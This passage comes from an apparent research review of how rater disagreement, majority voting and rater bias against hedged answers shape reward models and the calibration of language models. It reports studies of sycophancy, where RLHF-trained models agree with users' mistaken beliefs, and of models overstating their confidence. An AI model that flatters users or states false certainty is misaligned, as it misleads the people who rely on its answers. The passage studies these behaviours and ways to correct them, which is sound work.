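Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A, and a developer asks five of them and records only the winner. A wins if three, four or five raters choose it, which happens 68.3% of the time (34.6% + 25.9% + 7.8%). The margin rises from 0.41 to 0.77.

The table combines the two effects. Each cell gives the share of labels for A, then the margin.

| How the developer gets each label | 60% of careful raters prefer A | 90% of careful raters prefer A |
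|---|---|---|
| One careful rater | 60%, 0.41 | 90%, 2.20 |
| One rater, with 30% coin flips | 57%, 0.28 | 78%, 1.27 |
| Majority of five careful raters | 68%, 0.77 | 99%, 4.75 |
| Majority of five, with 30% coin flips | 63%, 0.53 | 93%, 2.52 |

In both columns, the majority vote raises the recorded certainty more than the coin flips lower it. The data therefore look more certain than careful raters are, even though almost a third of the votes were random.

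A margin of 0.77 accurately predicts what a panel of five would decide, which may be what the developer wants for a factual comparison. The margin is overconfident if the developer treats it as the chance that one person would prefer A.

With an even number of raters, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule can decide the label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that MultiPref's two specialists disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a "majority" label from those two depends on the tie-breaking rule for about half the dataset.

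### Shared cues create a preference

Suppose careful raters split evenly between A and B, but 40% of all raters can't judge the pair. If those raters guess at random, the labels still split 50–50. If they all pick the longer answer, and that is A, then A gets 70% of the labels (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4), and the reward margin that fits the labels (their log-odds) rises from 0 to 0.85. Recording only the majority vote of five raters would raise A's expected share to 84% and the margin to 1.64, even though careful raters are evenly split.

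A cue such as length can also reverse the recorded preference. Suppose 40% of raters can't judge and all pick answer B because it is longer. If 60% of the remaining, careful raters prefer A, A's share of all the votes drops from 60% to 36%.

Raters who have to guess may all rely on the same cue, such as length, because agreement checks reward it or because they are all in a hurry. More data then makes the reward model more confident in that cue. The model may also apply the cue to comparisons where nobody guessed. If it adds 0.85 to the score of any longer answer, a shorter answer that 60% of people prefer will lose, because its advantage in score is only 0.41. Held-back labels from the same raters won't reveal this error.

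### One label per comparison can look like certainty

Most comparisons have only one label, and training on a single hard label pushes the margin between the winner's and loser's rewards up without limit. The size of the push is 1 - P, where P is the probability the model already assigns to the winner. It shrinks from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.01 at a margin of 4.60, but never reaches zero.

Labels on similar comparisons usually limit the reward margin between two answers. Suppose one rater judges each of 1,000 different pairs, and in every pair 60% of raters would prefer the answer with a worked example. A model that uses only the presence of the worked example will learn a margin of 0.41, which gives that answer a 60% chance of winning. A model that can memorise every pair can instead give all 1,000 recorded winners a 99% chance, including the roughly 400 that lack the worked example.

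New comparisons can reveal this overconfidence. If a model assigns a 99% probability to responses that only 60% of raters prefer, its average log loss is 1.85, compared with 0.67 for a model that assigns 60%. This makes the overconfidence easier to detect than a shared cue.

Small datasets make overconfidence more likely. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a separate preference model to each simulated rater from only 20 comparisons. With so few comparisons, a simple rule sometimes separates all the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and the best-fitting weights then grow without limit. The usual remedy, which that project also uses, is a penalty on large weights. For a single label, adding 0.05 times the squared margin to the loss would stop the margin between the two answers' scores at about 1.6, which corresponds to an 84% predicted chance that the rater prefers the chosen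 answer. The size of the penalty determines that 84%, so it would be the same whether the rater was sure or guessing.

### Certainty without any guesses

The Bradley–Terry formula can also overstate a preference when every rater is sure of their choice. It gives each answer a single score, and one set of scores may not represent the preferences of raters who disagree.

Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three answers A, C, B, and the other 49 rank them C, B, A. A beats C 51–49. But if the data cover all three pairs equally, the best-fitting scores rank C first and predict that 67% of raters prefer C to A. C scores higher than A because all 100 raters prefer C to B.

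*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that reward models trained this way behave much like a Borda count, a voting method that favours compromise candidates over ones that divide voters. *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that the same training loss does pick the majority's side when it is fitted to a single pair. A developer can therefore get a confident prediction about an almost even split even when every annotator rates carefully.

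### What happened on contested comparisons

*Diverging Preferences* tested reward models on real disagreements between raters, using the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The datasets' creators had previously released only combined labels. A comparison was contested if raters chose different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39% of comparisons in MultiPref were contested, and 24% in HelpSteer2.

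They then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. These were the main ones apart from refusals:

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
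| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Raters also disagreed about pairs in which both answers refused, which made up 20% of the MultiPref sample. *Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement reflects people's differing preferences instead of mistakes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that ratings in the same two datasets often form clusters or opposite camps, which fits that conclusion. But *Diverging Preferences* relies on its researchers' own judgment of the causes, and a rater who couldn't judge the content and picked the longer answer would look the same as one who values detail.

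The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One version learned from majority labels and another from every rater's label separately. The table gives the average probability each version assigned to the answer it favoured, so 50% is the minimum.

| Test comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
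|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the majority-trained model was slightly more confident on contested comparisons than on agreed ones. Its confidence on the contested ones averaged 79.8%, even though at most three of the four raters (75%) could have chosen the same answer. The model may be less overconfident than this gap suggests, because even when 90% of all people prefer A, one of the four raters will sometimes choose B, and the comparison will count as contested.

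Comparing a model's average confidence with its accuracy gives a rough measure of overconfidence across the whole test set. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 76.2% but matched only 66.3% of individual raters' judgements. The model trained on all labels had an average confidence of 64.7% and an accuracy of 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about four points with majority labels and one point with all labels. This pattern is expected from the arithmetic of majority voting, and training on all labels largely removed the excess confidence on average.

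Even when trained on every vote, the model was almost as confident on MultiPref's contested comparisons (66.3%) as on its agreed ones (66.9%). The researchers also tested whether a small margin could identify a contested comparison, using a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The four Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models, from Skywork and Nvidia, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

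Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, did somewhat better. The best of them reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

### The same problem in AI judges

An AI judge could call a tie when people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether one does, using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of comparisons where raters disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. It picked a winner in only 42.6% of the comparisons that most raters had called ties, so it could recognise some ties but did not call more of them when raters disagreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when raters disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

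When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. In a separate test on ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while answers that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.9. Both can be reasonable, so a developer whose model asks for clarification may lose points for a policy that many users would accept.

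The researchers used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another model's answer in five of the six. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability.

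### How well calibrated are newer reward models?

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by probability, compare each group's average probability with how often its predictions came true, and average the gaps. If a model gives every prediction a probability of 80% and 70% of them come true, the error is 10 points.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Errors on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, mostly stayed below 10 points. Small models' predictions were mostly near 50%, and the rest were slightly overconfident. Larger models made disappointing gains on a score that penalises confident mistakes, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The results may make the methods look better than they are, because the researchers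 kept only settings whose error was below 5 points on a validation set.

Other results vary widely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7 points for a baseline built on Qwen-2.5-32B and 5.2 points for its best model, which learned to predict quality grades. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.8 points, but only after using half the test data to rescale the margins. This shows that its margins can be converted into good probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the raw margins were the right size.

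These tests mostly measure whether a model picks the designated better answer, so a model can do well on them without predicting how people would split. They may also leave out the relevant cases. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that on RewardBench 2, better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate, but it excluded the benchmark's "Ties" category because its method requires a single best answer.

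Small margins do contain some information about uncertainty. *CAMEL* (2026) found that one judging model's mistakes clustered in comparisons where the margin between its verdict and the alternative was small. This doesn't contradict *Diverging Preferences*, because a model can have small margins on comparisons it tends to get wrong and large margins on those that divide people.

Two studies come closer to measuring calibration against a spread of opinion:

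- *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 comparisons, all for open-ended prompts such as writing a motto. Six leading reward models and four AI judges tracked people's ratings less well when raters disagreed or found the answers similar. Correlations tend to fall whenever the human ratings leave little variation to predict, though, so the drop is not a direct measure of overconfidence.
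- Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared AI judges' stated probabilities with ten votes on each of 1,000 comparisons. Before any special training, the error was 9 to 14 points for Gemma-2-9B and 17 to 22 for Qwen-2.5-7B, depending on how the researchers obtained the probability. But the "voters" were another AI model playing different personas, which may not disagree in the way people do.

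There is no good estimate of how overconfident late-2026 reward models are on contested human comparisons. The best available figures are still those for the Llama-3 models, which assigned a probability of about 80% to the response they scored higher when at most three in four raters had chosen it. A developer could get a current figure by running a new reward model on the 500 comparisons with 25 judgements each and comparing its predicted probabilities with the actual share of raters who chose each response.

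### From a small margin to a consistent behaviour

A reward model's margins don't have to be too large for the finished language model to become one-sided. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the exact solution to this problem. For any two answers, it gives

new odds = old odds × exp(β × margin)

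where β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose haste makes raters choose the sourdough answer without a hedge 53% of the time, as in the earlier example, when careful raters would split evenly. The margin is only 0.12. If the starting model hedges in half its answers and nothing else affects the score, training changes the share of answers without a hedge as follows:

| β | Raters split 53–47 | Raters split 60–40 |
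|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 60% |
| 5 | 65% | 88% |
| 20 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

At a β of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and higher values exaggerate it. The settings that *RewardUQ* tried for DPO correspond to values of 10, 20 and 100. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so the exaggeration may be weaker in practice, but a 53–47 lean among raters could plausibly become a consistent preference in the model.

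Random guessing therefore offers little protection. It shrinks the margin from 2.20 to 1.27 in the first example, but a β about 1.7 times as large would restore the original odds. Guessing doesn't change which response is preferred, and strong training exploits that preference.

In another method, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. If half the answers hedge and every answer without a hedge scores even 0.01 higher than every answer with one, the best of four will lack a hedge 94% of the time. Other differences in quality would normally outweigh such a small advantage, so the effect is strongest when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

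Shapira and colleagues tested this amplification on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Under best-of-N sampling, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often as N grew on those questions, and less often on the rest.

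This is good evidence that the way a reward model leans predicts how behaviour will change. It doesn't show that guessing caused the lean, since raters may really prefer answers that agree with the user. The experiment also didn't test length or a confident tone, although the formula applies to any feature that affects the score. If a model always hedges or never does, there is no variation in hedging for training to amplify.

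The average lean can also mislead when training is strong, because a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh it. And the reward model may misjudge the answers that training produces. *CHARM* (2025) found that five reward models rated one preference-tuned model, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, differently from Chatbot Arena voters.

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing. They haven't tested this version in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A developer could apply the same idea to length, which is easy to measure, but would first have to know that raters were using length to guess.

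## Do raters mark down answers that admit doubt, and do models learn from it?

Raters choose answers with hedges slightly less often than answers without them, and reward models penalise hedges much more heavily. In the best-known preference data, an answer with a hedge won about 47% of the time. In a 2026 test of five reward models, adding a hedge to a correct answer made the models score it above a wrong one about 23 percentage points less often. It's much less clear that this penalty makes language models overconfident. Training a language model against one of those reward models did not change its stated confidence, and the stated confidence of some leading 2026 models is lower than their accuracy justifies.

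### Hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for hedges, such as "I think it's", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's". The datasets included early comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one synthetic set. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, because each comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer.

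| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | How often such an answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

Raters slightly preferred plain answers, which contained neither hedges nor emphatic phrases. In pairwise comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The researchers conclude that people are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

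Another explanation is that the hedged answers were worse. In a different part of the study, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, using 49 prompts. Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time on average, but hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so the hedges did carry some information about accuracy. Blind guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

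Suppose a rater ignores tone, picks the correct answer, and flips a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. An answer with a 53% chance of being right would then beat one with a 32% chance in about 60% of comparisons. Such a rater could therefore produce a larger gap than the one in the preference data, so counting hedges can't separate a dislike of doubt from a dislike of errors. This doesn't rule out a real bias, because the datasets contain different models' answers to different prompts.

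### Assertive wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the answers, and another marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

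| Hidden instruction | Answers in which raters saw a factual error | Answers in which the researchers saw one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked errors in cautious answers three times as often as in assertive ones. By the researchers' count, though, the cautious answers had about half as many factual errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' figures seem to come from roughly 50 or 60 answers per row, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by chance.

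Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence that raters dislike doubt, because the instruction to sound cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater who marks that answer down isn't punishing honest doubt. Raters may also have called some answers assertive because they were good.

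Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different prompt. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the mismatch did not make the facts any less true. Raters may form a general impression first and then judge the details to match it, which suggests how tone might also affect error-checking.

### Would more time or better sources help?

Raters might mark down hedged answers because they can't check the facts and rely on tone instead. If so, better working conditions should reduce the bias. But if people enjoy reading firm answers, even experts with unlimited time would mark down hedges.

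We found no experiment that varies raters' time, expertise or access to sources and measures how they respond to hedges. The nearest evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues, who told raters to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The raters still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

The raters' pay may explain why they missed the errors. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers, and judge each answer for seven kinds of error. Anyone who looked up every fact would have earned much less per hour. Access to sources was evidently not enough, but the study can't show whether paying raters for the time to use them would have been. The researchers did find the errors, but they differed from the raters in expertise and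 motivation as well as time, and they knew what they were testing.

Choosing the more confident answer can also be sensible when a rater can't check the answers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, so tone was a useful clue. It becomes less useful if training on these choices makes a model sound confident regardless of accuracy. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) finds that models' hedges are already an unreliable guide to their accuracy.

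People can use hedges well when their results depend on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent. Players gained a point if they relied on a correct answer from the agent, lost a point if they relied on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look up the answer instead. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

- In one version, Marvin hedged only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones.
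- In another, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers early in the game. Players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although Marvin's wording was accurate by then.
- In a third, Marvin hedged on five correct answers early on. Players did badly at first (66%) but recovered fully (98%).

Overconfidence therefore did more lasting damage than excessive caution. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers.

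A preference form normally gives raters no such stake in whether an answer is true, so it's plausible that rating conditions contribute to the bias against hedges. But a player might use Marvin's hedges to decide which answers to look up and still give a higher rating to an assistant that never hedged.

In a separate test without scoring, players relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. Leaving out the hedge therefore makes an assistant seem as sure as writing "I'm certain" does. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this work on overreliance beyond English.

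### What reward models have learned

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model that OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had trained on the four datasets. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges -1.86. If the gap between plain statements and hedges is converted to a win rate, plain statements would win more than 99% of the time, although hedged answers had won 47% of their comparisons in the training data. However, each "answer" in the test was only an opening phrase such as "I think it's", without the name of a city, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the model rates complete answers.

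In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score, such as "Confidence: 9", to otherwise unchanged answers from RewardBench. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. An added prompt explained the scale. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for answers that the benchmark marks as worse. When a better answer had a low score and a worse answer had a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often.

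Raters probably didn't directly cause the reward models' preference for high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no such scores, which means few raters can have chosen between an answer with a confidence of 9 and one with a 2. The reward models may have learned a mild bias against hedged wording and extended it to low scores, or they may treat a high number near an answer as a good grade for that answer.

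The most careful test of hedges is by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge questions with known solutions. They then checked how often five reward models scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one. The table shows how many percentage points the hedge lowered accuracy, before and after a correction.

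| Reward model | Cost of a hedge | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | -3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | -1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The DeBERTa model, the one Zhou and colleagues tested, looks less biased than the newer models. But it picked the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose.

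A reward model can reasonably score a correct answer higher when it is stated plainly than when it is hedged, but it shouldn't do the same for a wrong answer. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. The one clear exception to this pattern was the Allen AI model on a set of questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

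Fein and colleagues used linear probes to correct the bias. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes a score.

1. The researchers averaged these numbers over many hedged answers, and again over the same answers without hedges.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that stands for hedging.
3. For each new answer, they removed the part of its numbers that lies along this direction and then computed the score as usual.

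The correction removed nearly all the penalty without retraining and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. Before the correction, the Skywork Qwen 8B model scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one almost every time on MMLU. Afterwards, it did so 70% of the time on questions where it could identify the right answer and 50% of the time where it couldn't. The general penalty on hedges had hidden some information about which questions were hard for the model.

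The effect of the correction depends on its strength and on the model. In a second test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct and incorrect choices and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and its accuracy. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen 8B model, but removing one and a half times as much lowered it to 0.01. For the Skywork Llama model, even the standard amount lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

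The probe affected other biases differently. The newer models penalised long answers, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for earlier models' tendency to reward length. The Allen AI model chose a correct solution over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise and 56% when it was wordy, and the probe raised the second figure to 76%. The probe was less effective against sycophancy. On questions they could otherwise answer, the five models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, and the probe could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

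Fein and colleagues did not use the reward models they had corrected for hedging to train a language model. They also did not trace the bias to raters, so it could partly come from the language models the reward models were built on.

### From the reward model to the language model

If a 53–47 split against hedged answers reflects a real preference among raters, strong training could make a model avoid hedging consistently, as the earlier formula shows. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

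Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models at successive stages of training. The base model and the one trained on example answers used more hedges than expressions of certainty, but the model trained with RLHF did the opposite. Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal. These comparisons suggest that RLHF caused the shift, but the models may have differed in other ways too.

Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Two public models gave a range of scores before preference training, while their counterparts trained with PPO (a reinforcement-learning method common in RLHF) or DPO gave mostly high ones.

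However, higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration. The researchers also trained their own models. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, when Llama3-8B answered without showing its working. PPO-M and PPO-C are the researchers' two corrections.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
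| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but here it improved on four of the six tests, probably because accuracy rose faster than confidence. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, while average stated confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%, assuming the model was overconfident at every level. For Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, calibration got worse on most tests with direct answers, but by less than two points.

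PPO-M changes the reward model. It trains further on existing comparisons with random confidence scores attached, and learns to prefer a high score on the chosen answer and a low score on the rejected one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward - recent average) × (confidence - 0.5)

The program removes the stated confidence from the answer before computing the reward, and rescales confidence to run from 0 to 1. If an answer's reward is one point above average, the program adds 0.8 for a stated confidence of 0.9 and subtracts 0.8 for a stated confidence of 0.1. It does the reverse if the reward is one point below average.

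Both corrections reduced the calibration error on all six tests and barely changed scores on two benchmarks of general conversation and problem-solving. But they mostly made the model less confident overall. On CommonsenseQA, they did not improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of this where 0.5 is chance, ordinary PPO scored 0.58, PPO-M 0.56 and PPO-C 0.58. Both methods also use preference as a stand-in for truth. If raters preferred a wrong answer because it sounded sure, PPO-M would train the reward model to score that answer higher when it is paired with high confidence.

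*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between how a reward model scores hedging and how confident the trained model becomes. The researchers trained a small Llama model against the Skywork Llama reward model, which loses 27 points of accuracy when a correct answer hedges. After 600 training steps, the language model's stated confidence and accuracy had not changed. Its confidence rose only when the researchers added a penalty for long answers. It then also answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, though its multiple-choice results held steady.

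Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected the training from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism may have contributed. The heavier penalty subtracted eight points of reward per 100 tokens, so deleting a ten-token hedge was an easy way to gain 0.8 points. If so, a developer trying to fix a different bias could unintentionally remove hedges.

The result shows that a reward model can be heavily biased against hedges without making the language model trained with it state more confidence. It doesn't rule out that preference training can increase stated confidence, because the starting model had already been through instruction training, which may have removed most of its hedges and left the reward model little to penalise.

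### Other causes of overconfidence

Models can become overconfident even when raters are unbiased, and one of several causes is how developers grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues consider tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, abstaining never scores better on average than guessing. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions would average 200 points by guessing and none by abstaining, but guessing would also produce an average of 800 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues find that the vast majority of popular evaluations use this kind of grading.

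If a wrong answer lost c points instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, as in the Marvin game, the threshold is 50%.

This argument explains why a model would rarely say "I don't know". It explains less well why a model would say it is 95% sure when it should be less sure, because right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalize a model for guessing and adding that it is only 20% sure. Popular tests also affect training only indirectly, when developers choose models and methods that score well on them.

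The same arithmetic applies more directly when training rewards only a correct final answer, as it often does in mathematics. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. But reasoning seems to help with stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and about 0.12 with more.

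*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), found a similar difference between models. The models predicted how long a person would live and estimated how likely the prediction was to fall within a given range. Five reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average and right 54.2% of the time, while six chat models were 66.5% confident and right 52.8% of the time. The chat group included smaller and older models, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

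Reinforcement learning can also make a model's token probabilities more extreme even if raters don't mark down doubt and the reward model is well calibrated. As the earlier formula shows, strong training exaggerates even an accurate 60–40 preference. The best-known example is a plot in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions much less closely after this later training than before it.

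*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how models express doubt, describes a 2023 study in which RLHF made token probabilities less well calibrated but stated percentages better calibrated. The GPT-4 plot, which shows token probabilities, is therefore poor evidence that RLHF makes an assistant's statements overconfident.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Results from 2026 range from slight underconfidence to extreme overconfidence, depending on the model and the task. These figures come from tests that asked models to state their confidence:

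| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming the author of a text | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming the author of a text | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Naming the author of a text | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming the author of a text | 43% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
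| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The authorship results are from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the chart results are from Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), and the conjecture results are from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues. The model in the conjecture test chose the conjectures itself. It usually gave higher odds to those it went on to settle than to the rest, but its odds were far too high.

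Task difficulty explains some of the variation in overconfidence. Across the 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that Michael and colleagues tested, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This pattern can arise just because confidence varies less than accuracy between tasks. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence among a group of specialised judging models, while the choice of model explained only 15%. It also found that GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 16 points and GPT-6 Luna by 18 when they judged whether text contained hallucinations.

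*Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol assigned a probability of at least 90% to 180 of its 237 wrong answers on medical tests. Its confidence was still of some use. On one of the tests, among the half of its answers in which it was most confident, about 94% were right.

There are signs that models' calibration is improving. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, by up to 29 points. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Newer models aren't always better, though. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested had worse Brier scores than random guessing among four options with a constant 25% confidence. The worst of the five was one of Google's most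 recent models at the time.

Claude models are often underconfident in these tests. Anthropic says it uses human workers for preference selection, so such data evidently doesn't make a model overconfident on every task. However, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight models it tested overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, where Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the difference between developers comes from their preference data.

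In all these tests, models are asked for a number, but raters mostly judge prose that the models weren't asked to qualify. A model might give an accurate percentage when asked and still include no hedges in an ordinary answer. When Zhou and colleagues questioned 2023 models without mentioning confidence, only about 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. We found no comparable figure for models from late 2026.

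## Which payment schemes make it worthwhile to admit doubt?

Some payment schemes pay unsure raters best when they admit their doubt, provided the company can check some of the answers against a key. In experiments on labelling images, text and audio, one such scheme often halved the errors without costing more. But preferences often have no key, and the schemes designed to work without one are harder to explain and easier to game. Nobody seems to have tested any of these schemes on people paid to compare a language model's answers.

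### Paying for an honest percentage

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people earn the most on average by reporting the confidence they really have. For example, a rater might state the probability that answer A gets a historical date right, and the company then looks the date up. It pays $1 minus the Brier score, which here is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A rater who is really 60% sure of A can expect the following:

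| Stated probability | Pay if A is right | Pay if A is wrong | Average pay |
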